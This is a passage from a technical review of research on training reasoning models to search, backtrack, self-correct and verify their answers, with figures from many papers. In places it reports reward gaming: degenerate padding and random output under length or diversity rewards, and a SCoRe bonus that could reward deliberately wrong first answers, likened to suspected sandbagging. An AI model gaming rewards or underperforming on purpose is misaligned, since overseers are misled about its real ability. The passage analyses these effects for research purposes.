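The strength of this bound depends on ε, which they don't measure. If ε is one in a thousand, a trace of 8,000 tokens has a probability below 0.034%. If it is one in a million, the bound is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. A model in the middle of an equation has practically no chance of stopping, so ε is probably tiny, and the proof shows only that long traces can be rare. Training can also lower the chance of stopping, which is the effect Setlur and colleagues describe.

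The method doesn't depend on the proof. When an answer is wrong, the method lowers the reward in proportion to how far the trace falls short of a target length, which is set somewhat above the starting model's usual length on that problem. The reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on length. A second penalty applies when the same ten-token sequences recur more than ten times. The length penalty departs from a pure outcome reward, but it strengthens the pressure toward longer traces that failures already create.

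On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks to 53.8%, from 49.4% with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that makes its updates at the level of whole traces. The abstract also reports a gain of 2.7 points on tests outside maths, but the results table lists that figure for ordinary GRPO and a gain of 1.5 points over GSPO. The maths gain shrank as models grew, from 7.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 4.4 at 4 billion and 2.5 at 8 billion, so the method may help larger models less.

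The failed variants show that length and search are only loosely connected. With the length term alone, accuracy improved, but the model padded its traces with repetition. Demanding 8,000 extra tokens at once led to repetitive loops. When Wang and colleagues instead rewarded the number of distinct ten-token sequences, the model produced random characters and irrelevant formatting symbols, and its accuracy collapsed.

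### Short traces joined by summaries

A model trained with a fixed token budget learns to finish within it, because only traces that do so can earn a reward. If the model reasons past that budget, it is also working from a longer text than any it saw in training. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by keeping each trace short. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and discards the trace. It then starts a new trace from the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning in total.

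In training, the model runs three rounds on each problem. The algorithm picks two of the summaries, has the model write eight new traces from each, and applies GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward. It also stores summaries and restarts from them later, so the model practises late rounds without regenerating the earlier ones. On AIME 2025, a second training stage with stored summaries added 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 at 192,000.

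The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table shows results on the November 2025 HMMT and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science problems. The versions that use summaries had 192,000 tokens on HMMT and 256,000 on FrontierScience.

| Model | HMMT (%) | FrontierScience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16,000 tokens | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Base model + standard RL, 32,000 tokens | 48.3 | 21.5 |
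| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 81,000 tokens | 62.5 | 25.7 |
| Base model with summaries | 56.7 | 29.5 |
| Standard RL with summaries | 60.2 | 33.5 |
| Trained on summaries | 66.3 | 34.1 |

The trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with about 512,000 tokens, 32 times its training budget. But the summary loop alone, which needed no training, supplied 16.9 of the 26.5 points between the first and last rows on HMMT. On FrontierScience, the model with standard RL did almost as well as the specially trained one once it could use summaries, so the case that this training teaches a more general skill is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest.

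Summaries also worked better than the full record: the base model scored 56.7% on HMMT with summaries, compared with 50.0% when it had to refine its entire previous response. LaMer's agents likewise did better with their own reflections than with the raw history of their attempts. Very short summaries hurt performance, and so did cutting each round to 4,000 tokens, because the model then had little progress to pass on.

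Wu and colleagues also collected problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per try, the untrained model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 tries, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. This is stronger evidence of discovery than the *e3* results, because repeated sampling had found no correct answers for training to make more likely.

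The training still favors quick results. Each round is rewarded only for its own final answer, so a first round that rules out bad approaches without reaching an answer gets no reward, even if the second round succeeds because of it. The algorithm also doesn't train the model to write better summaries, although the next round depends on their quality.

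## Learning to backtrack and to correct errors

A longer trace gives a model room for more attempts, and a new attempt can reuse steps from an earlier one. If only the last step of a ten-step solution is wrong, the model can keep the first nine and redo the tenth. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) describes a partial solution as a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ. An ordinary step leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, while backtracking returns from sᵢ to an earlier state sⱼ (j < i), from which the model continues differently.

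A model can also recover from a mistake by rewriting the whole answer while referring to the failed one, or by starting over without using it. Backtracking saves the most work when solutions are long. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. It then gets the whole solution right 35% of the time, so if it starts over after every failed solution, it writes about 29 steps on average. A model that notices each mistake at once and goes back one step writes about 11. This saving depends on the model's ability to notice mistakes, which is a separate skill from backtracking.

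### A search written out as text

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* includes a small example from Countdown. That 2026 paper's puzzle is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. A solver program searches depth-first, which means that it follows one line of play to its end before trying another:

1. It computes 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. The 3 still has to be used, and both 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 miss the target.
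2. It returns to the start and computes 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These give 11 and 1, so this line fails too.
3. It returns to the start again and computes 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. Their sum is 10.

In the written trace, a return is just another line of text, such as "Moving to Node #0".

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced this format in *Stream of Search (SoS)* and trained a language model on it. They ran 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 four-number puzzles and wrote out the searches in full, including the 43% that never found a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained only on these traces solved 51.3% of new puzzles, while an identical model trained only on the best solution to each puzzle solved 25.7%. Because the first model could make many attempts within its 4,096 tokens and the second could make only one, the result shows that writing out a search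 helps, but not that it is the best use of the tokens.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either with STaR or with a reinforcement algorithm that rewarded correct and short traces. Each method added five or six points. The improved models also solved about 36% of the training puzzles in a set on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The 4% is better evidence of new search behaviour, because another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of the puzzles in the first set.

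### Revising a whole answer

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to rewrite complete answers. Their method, RISE, has the model attempt a problem, adds a fixed instruction to correct the answer, and trains the model on a better answer, so that it practises correcting its own mistakes. The better answer comes either from a stronger model or from the best of several new attempts by the same model.

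On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B trained with RISE got 35.3% right on its first answer and 59.2% with a majority vote over five successive answers. A majority vote over five independent answers got only 50.6%, so revising worked better than starting afresh. However, the corrections used in training came from a stronger model. When Llama-3-8B learned only from its own best attempts, five successive answers got 73.8%, less than the 80.7% from five independent ones.

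In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to train a model to correct its own errors without help from a stronger model. Before this training, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time. When it was then told to fix any errors, accuracy fell to 41.4%, because it changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

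Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections hardly helped, partly because the mistakes in the examples differed from the model's own. In a programming test, a model trained on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired another model's programs almost as well as a model trained with the method Kumar and colleagues proposed (59.8% against 60.6%). But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

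The other reason was that the models learned not to change their answers, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. RL on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but not the collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by improving its answer on the second attempt, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Only learning to improve helps on new problems, where the first answer is more often wrong, but the reward doesn't favour it. In plain RL, both answers improved by about the same amount, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. Kumar and colleagues compare this to memorisation in meta-learning, which is also what the robot zookeeper did when it learned its training maps instead of looking through the windows.

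Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises any drift of the first answer away from the original model's. The model can then gain reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the total reward with α = 2.

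| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus raises the reward for correcting a wrong answer, lowers it for spoiling a right one, and adds nothing if the revision doesn't change whether the answer is right. But when α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more total reward than two right ones, so a model could gain by getting the first answer wrong, much like the sandbagging that Ai and colleagues suspect in MRT. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

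After training with SCoRe, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between the two answers, so Kumar and colleagues describe the change as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, up from 9.5% before training. On HumanEval, a programming test, most of the improvement came from corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems.

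Removing the first stage of the method cut the gain from the first answer to the second on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote added 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent and 10.5 when half were revisions. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so it is unclear how far the skill would extend over a long trace.

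### Sequential search against parallel sampling

Models trained with RISE and SCoRe rewrite the answer from the start, while MRT trained its Llama models to resume from a faulty step. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) make the most careful comparison between true backtracking and fresh attempts. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from complete depth-first searches and wrote a single long trace. Another learned only from the correct solutions inside those searches and wrote many short answers in parallel at test time.

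The training data came from 500,000 Countdown puzzles and about 2.8 million hard Sudokus. The solver had solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles and 98% of the Sudokus. Qin and colleagues tested each model on 200 new puzzles. They matched the two approaches by compute, measured in arithmetic operations, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, so one long trace takes more compute than several short ones with the same total length. The parallel model got credit if any of its answers was right, which is reasonable for puzzles that a program can check instantly.

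Parallel sampling won on Countdown at every budget, and sequential search won on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues identify two reasons why backtracking did badly on Countdown:

- **The model copied a poor strategy.** It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first solver. The parallel model usually needed fewer than ten tries, even on puzzles where the solver had gone through far more dead ends. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but not enough to overtake the parallel model.
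- **The traces spelled out too much.** When the training traces left out one step that the model could work out internally, it solved 124 of the 200 puzzles instead of 102, and roughly matched the parallel model. It lost 19 of the puzzles that the original had solved, though.

Increasing model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't close the gap on Countdown. The parallel model kept improving, but the backtracking model didn't, apparently because it was already close to the limit of the solver it was imitating.

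Sudoku differs from Countdown mainly in depth. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. If a puzzle needs three guesses, each right half the time, an independent attempt succeeds one time in 8 on average. With 20 guesses, each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about one time in 87, and every failure throws away all the correct guesses before the error. To test the effect of depth, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles into one, which shrank the parallel model's lead and sometimes reversed it. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were inconclusive.

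Further training with GRPO helped the backtracking model, which had at first imitated search poorly, more than the parallel model, which had learned only solutions. The backtracking model trained on the same puzzles as before, yet its accuracy on Countdown rose to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the solver it had learned from. Its mistakes also matched the solver's less closely. GRPO taught the parallel model to solve just over 40% of the puzzles on its first try, but it could already solve these within 64 tries, and its answers became so alike that extra samples helped little.

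### How many backtracks to demonstrate

Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in the examples used to train a model before RL. They built traces that leave the correct path, return to the last correct state and continue to the solution. Each training set contained traces with a fixed number of backtracks. They trained a model to imitate one set, then trained it with RL, using a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the correct format. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

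| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

On a third task, Arc-1D, where the model must find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, examples without backtracks worked best for all three models. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks in the examples. Three tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and the two zero scores for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku look like failed training runs rather than an effect of the number of backtracks. The Countdown result is firmer, because one backtrack was best for all three models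 and also for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one and 35.2% with none.

The examples may start a behaviour that RL then extends. A Countdown example with one backtrack can be little more than 100 tokens long, but after training on the examples and then RL, the 3-billion-parameter model's output averaged about 800 tokens, long enough for many backtracks. With RL alone, the same model reached 47.9% on Countdown and never began to improve on Sudoku.

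In a small test outside puzzles, Cai and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on worked solutions to MATH problems, which a much larger model had rewritten so that each contained one error and a recovery. The small model scored 25.7%, compared with 20.8% after training on the original solutions. The larger model's wording may account for some of that gain.

### Why imitation may not teach a way back

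In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove for a simple case that RL on outcomes can teach efficient backtracking when imitating perfect solutions can't. They represent reasoning as a walk through a maze. W corridors lead from a fork to W dead ends, one of which is the target. Each corridor has K stages, and at each stage L parallel paths join the same two points. The model has learned the maze in pre-training, but at first it chooses among the available paths at random.

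The imitating model trains only on shortest routes to a target, so it learns to keep going forward. These routes never include walking back, so its behaviour after a dead end stays random. With L = 5, it has a 5/36 chance of getting back past one stage without turning round. Whenever it turns round, it follows the forward moves it learned all the way to the dead end again. Getting out of a corridor with 15 stages takes 15 such successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in 7 trillion.

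The RL model receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. It also walks into wrong corridors, where the penalty teaches it to keep going back once it has turned back. Wei and Kim prove that expected search time grows in proportion to W × K for the RL model and W × Lᴷ for the imitating model. In their simulation with 15 corridors, 15 stages and 5 paths per stage, the RL model needed about 900 steps.

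The exponential gap depends on strong assumptions. The model chooses each step knowing only its last one, not the target or any earlier steps, whereas a language model can read its whole trace. When Wei and Kim add a helper that blocks any step already taken, the imitating model's time grows only with W × K × L, and the gap shrinks to a factor of L. The reward also penalizes length, which a plain outcome reward does not, although they expect a fixed token budget to have a similar effect.

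They also found that a model trained to imitate the RL model's traces, wrong corridors included, searches as efficiently as the RL model, so imitation itself isn't the obstacle. This fits the Stream of Search result, where models learned more from examples of failed lines than from perfect solutions.

### A procedure or a habit

The models in these studies seem to learn both the wording of backtracking and a procedure for searching, and a few experiments separate the two. In one, Cai and colleagues paired each Countdown puzzle in the warm-up data with a backtracking trace from a different puzzle, and RL then made almost no progress. One of the resulting outputs contains the usual backtracking phrases, but they don't help solve the puzzle. The model rejects a number, writes that it is returning to step 2, reaches 933, writes that this matches the problem, and then gives an unrelated expression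 as its answer. Warm-up traces that belonged to the right puzzle but ended in a wrong answer did much less harm, and on some tasks they helped. Apparently, it matters more that the search in the examples is connected to the problem than that its result is correct.

A model can also backtrack without copying phrases such as "Wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions. In 72% of the switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

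Models can also search from positions that were not in their training examples. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) gave a Stream of Search model the opening of an optimal solution, a kind of start it had not seen in training, and the model still found solutions. It did better with longer openings, though these also left it less to search. Together with the GRPO run in which Qin and colleagues' model surpassed its solver, this is good evidence that models can learn a search procedure that works within one game.

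Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a realistic subject in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. They counted phrases of explicit self-correction in 8,000 traces from each of three models: a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, a copy of it trained with RL, and another copy trained to imitate a stronger model's successful traces.

| Model | Corrections per trace | In correct traces | In incorrect traces |
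|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After RL | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After imitation | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

RL barely changed the total number of corrections, but a larger share of them occurred in successful traces. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting effort to problems it can solve. Part of the change may have occurred because the RL model solved harder problems, which need more corrections anyway. The imitating model wrote the longest traces but corrected itself least. Unless it used correction phrases that the count missed, it learned to write at length like its teacher without learning to correct itself more.

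It is much less certain how far such a procedure carries over to other tasks. The Qwen2.5-3B model trained on Countdown with RL alone backtracked on that task, but it still solved no Sudokus, and its score on logic puzzles fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. With RISE, a Llama 2 model trained on MATH gained 13.3 points over five turns on the easier GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K gained only 0.1 on MATH. Models that are able to backtrack also don't always use the option well. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo their moves in a spatial puzzle. Several weaker models backtracked heavily and gained 1.1 to 2.7 points, while stronger ones such as GPT-OSS 120B hardly ever backtracked and lost 1.8 to 5.8.

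## Self-verification in place of a reward signal

Backtracking is useful only if a model notices its mistakes. Inside a closed trace, the model gets no reward that would reveal them, so it has to judge each answer itself. It uses that judgement to decide when to stop, whether to revise or abandon an answer, and which candidate to submit.

Recent models often make such judgements. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check". They found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. How much these checks help depends on how often they are wrong.

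### The ceiling set by an imperfect judge

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, independently of the others. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and the model submits the first answer it accepts. (The earlier formula 1 − pᵏ assumed a perfect judge, with s = 1 and f = 0.) Each attempt ends the search with a correct answer with probability cs and with a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)f. Otherwise the model tries again, which happens with probability q = 1 − cs − (1 − c)f. With unlimited attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

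cs + q·cs + q²·cs + … = cs / (1 − q) = cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

The table gives accuracy in percent for c = 0.2 and s = 0.9, counting a search that runs out of attempts as a failure.

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 58 | 75 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With f = 0.3, ten attempts already reach the ceiling of 43%, and a larger token budget adds nothing. The other 57% of submissions are wrong answers that passed the check. The search throws away wrong answers that look wrong and keeps those that look right, so it selects for whatever the judge accepts. (Reward hacking works in a similar way, with the training reward as the judge.)

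The ceiling depends on s and f only through their ratio, because the odds that a submitted answer is right are c/(1 − c) × s/f. Halving both leaves the ceiling unchanged but doubles the number of attempts needed. A strict judge that rejects many correct answers can therefore be better than a lenient one, if there are enough tokens for the extra attempts.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of measured error rates, includes an example of each kind. One language model used as a judge on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With c = 0.2, its ceiling would be 38%. A specialised judge, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its ceiling would be 88%, but the search would take about seven attempts on average instead of two. The comparison probably makes the specialised judge look better than it is, because its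 test used artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to catch than a model's real mistakes.

Hard problems have lower ceilings. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 99% for a problem the model solves 80% of the time, and 27% for one it solves 2% of the time. If half the problems are of each kind, an answer the judge accepts on the first attempt is right 93% of the time. If the judge rejects four attempts and accepts the fifth, that answer is right only 32% of the time, because the problem is probably a hard one.

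Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They let models resample until a program passed the limited tests of the HumanEval benchmark, then used a much fuller set of tests to identify incorrect programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these programs, and some of the models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was not counted, and could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty.

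They used tests outside the model to judge attempts, and the attempts were independent. A model that learns from its failures within a trace raises c, which also raises the ceiling. It can also check an accepted answer again. Requiring both checks to pass lifts the ceiling from 43% to 69% in the example with f = 0.3 if the checks make independent errors, but it doesn't help if the second check repeats the errors of the first.

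### The verification-generation gap

The verification-generation gap is the extent to which a model is better at checking answers than at producing correct ones. In *e3*, Setlur and colleagues treat it as one case of a wider asymmetry between skills. They say a model benefits from an asymmetry if traces in which a check follows an attempt get more reward on average than all traces that contain an attempt, even though an ideal model would never need the check.

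Comparing the two accuracies directly can mislead. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a useless judge that rejects every answer is still right 80% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore use "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. In the table above, with unlimited attempts, the gain is 62 points for f = 0.05 and 23 points for f = 0.3.

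Across all 144 pairings of 12 solvers and 12 judges, this measure predicted the benefit of real resampling better with ten attempts than with three. But it can overstate the highest accuracy resampling can reach, because it pools easy and hard problems. In the half-easy, half-hard example, 93% of accepted answers are correct, but average accuracy with unlimited attempts would be only 63%.

A judge can also become more accurate without becoming more useful. *The Future of Facts* (2026) measured how well models recall facts and how well they check them. The largest version of GPT 5.4 scored 0.45 on producing facts. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true answers it judged correctly from 82% to 90%, but reduced the share of false answers it judged correctly from 64% to 61%. Its average accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 75%. If these scores are read as probabilities,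 filtering the model's answers with this judge would give at most about 65% accuracy at either effort level.

The gap varies a lot between tasks. Across nine tasks, Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on school and competition maths, Sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT. Solving a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but a solution can be checked quickly by looking at each row, column and box. The models had no such shortcut for checking the product of two matrices. They also had none for questions about science or general knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

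### Countdown and multiplication

Setlur and colleagues tested whether the gap matters for training by comparing two tasks with the same small model, Llama 3.2-3B. In Countdown, the model checks an attempt by working out the expression and comparing the result with the target. In the other task, multiplying two five-digit numbers without a calculator, it can check the whole answer only by repeating the multiplication or by dividing, according to Setlur and colleagues. (Schoolchildren learn a cheaper partial check, casting out nines, which compares sums of digits and catches about eight in nine random errors. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on which methods the model knows and uses.)

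On Countdown, accuracy improved steadily as the training budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and the traces grew longer with it. On multiplication, accuracy rose between budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. Trace length fluctuated during training and stayed well below the limit. At test time, the Countdown models kept improving with budgets far larger than those used in training, while 16 times as much compute raised multiplication accuracy by at most 2%.

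The Countdown model also got better at using its attempts in sequence. The advantage of one trace with 16 attempts over two traces with 8 attempts each grew during training. By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that their parallel model beat their backtracking model on Countdown, but their main comparison used models trained only to imitate searches.

In a third condition, Setlur and colleagues prompted stronger models to check each step where possible, then fine-tuned the multiplication model on the correct solutions those models produced. The checks covered intermediate results, such as the smaller multiplications that make up the full one. After reinforcement learning, the model produced longer traces and kept improving beyond its training budget, as on Countdown. The number of checks grew during training when failed traces were penalized, but otherwise stayed low. In the original multiplication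 model, it didn't grow with or without the penalty.

This is good evidence that outcome rewards can extend a habit of checking that already works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The solutions came from an R1-distilled 32-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o, so the small model may also have learned to multiply more accurately or lay out its work better. Fine-tuning on the same solutions with the checks removed would have separated these effects.

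### Reading correctness from hidden states

A model may have more information about whether an answer is right than it uses. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in six open reasoning models. They split each trace into stretches that contained an intermediate answer, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each answer against the known one, and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each stretch. They trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was right, and a weighted sum of the activations was often enough to do this.

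A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained and tested on MATH had an AUC of 0.84. The same probe scored 0.83 on the easier GSM8K problems but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. On AIME problems it scored 0.76, but its confidence differed from the true success rate by 28 percentage points on average. So the probe seems to have learned something about maths answers of familiar difficulty, rather than a general sign of correctness.

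Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH once the probe's estimated probability that an intermediate answer was correct reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about when to stop, but the model often kept reasoning anyway.

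It is less clear that the model itself represents the answer as correct, since the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples that the model never saw. The probe could also be detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in models that run their text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to predictions of correctness across different questions beyond what difficulty and other simple signals provided. But they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

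Even a real signal of correctness may be hard to use for anything except deciding when to stop reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that pushing two models' activations in the direction a probe associated with correct answers didn't consistently improve accuracy.

### The parts of a network that check

A probe can find information in a model but doesn't show whether the model uses it. To find out, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, disabled parts of a network and observed how its checks changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a recipe based on R1-Zero's. The trained model's traces were very regular, with a verdict at the end of every attempt. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it wrote "not 28" after trying 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "this works" after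 reaching 40 × 14 / 20.

The target appears in the prompt, so the model could check an attempt by looking back at the target. Lee and colleagues searched for attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that focused on the target when the model reached a correct answer. They found 33 among the network's 576 heads. When they disabled all 33, the model almost always failed to recognise correct solutions and kept searching. Disabling just three had nearly the same effect, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not.

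These heads activate parts of later layers that promote words such as "success". Switching off those parts made the model less confident in its verdict but usually didn't change it. Shifting the activations along the direction found by a probe could reverse the verdict either way, so that the model claimed success without having found a solution or rejected a correct one. In the formula, such changes can lower s or raise f without affecting the quality of the attempts.

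Much of this mechanism seems to exist before reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model five worked examples of the format, disabling the 33 heads also stopped it from recognising correct answers, at least at first. The three most important heads had a weaker effect in the base model than in the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

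R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, was harder to disrupt. With 351 of its 1,920 heads disabled, it usually rejected a correct solution at first but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. The researchers don't claim to have found the full circuit, and disabling other small sets of heads also disrupted verification in the Countdown model. The main limit is that the task states the answer in the prompt, where the model can look back at it. Most maths problems don't, so a model has to check its work against what it knows. It is still unclear where in the network that kind of checking happens.

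### Training a model to check itself

A model can make more checks in its traces without getting better at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO to solve maths problems and tested throughout training whether it could judge its own answers. The model got better at solving the problems but not at judging its answers.

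They then reversed the procedure, rewarding the model only for judging correctly whether a solution was right, though it still wrote solutions. Each batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not do well by accepting every one. Setlur and colleagues had suggested a similar method in January 2025 that would reward each check inside a trace separately, while Chen and colleagues trained checking as a separate task. The table compares the two kinds of training on six sets of maths problems. The last column shows how accurately each model judged solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

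| Model | Trained to | Maths accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Judging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Check | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Check | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Check | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think that better judgement lets a model skip pointless checks and fix real errors sooner. When they planted mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to check recovered more often than the one trained to solve. But the training also discarded overlong solutions, and a verdict may need less text than a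 solution, so the model may partly have learned to write less.

The claim that solving doesn't teach checking looks weaker for the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. Its judging accuracy was 64.5% before training, and both kinds of training raised it by similar amounts. When trained to check, it also did worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%), although it did better on AIME 2024. Alternating between the two tasks gave it the best average, 40.3%. These results may not hold for much larger models.

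Self-checking matters even more for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them. A second trained model graded the proofs. Because a grader can report faults that aren't there, DeepSeek added a check on whether the faults were real.

### Whether models favor their own answers

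Models have more trouble correcting an error in their own text than the same error from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models often corrected a mistake in the message but continued past it in their own answer. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this failure rate averaged 64.5% over 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. So the models could often recognise the error but didn't check for it without a prompt. This seems more like a missing habit of checking than a preference for their own work, and reasoning models learn that habit.

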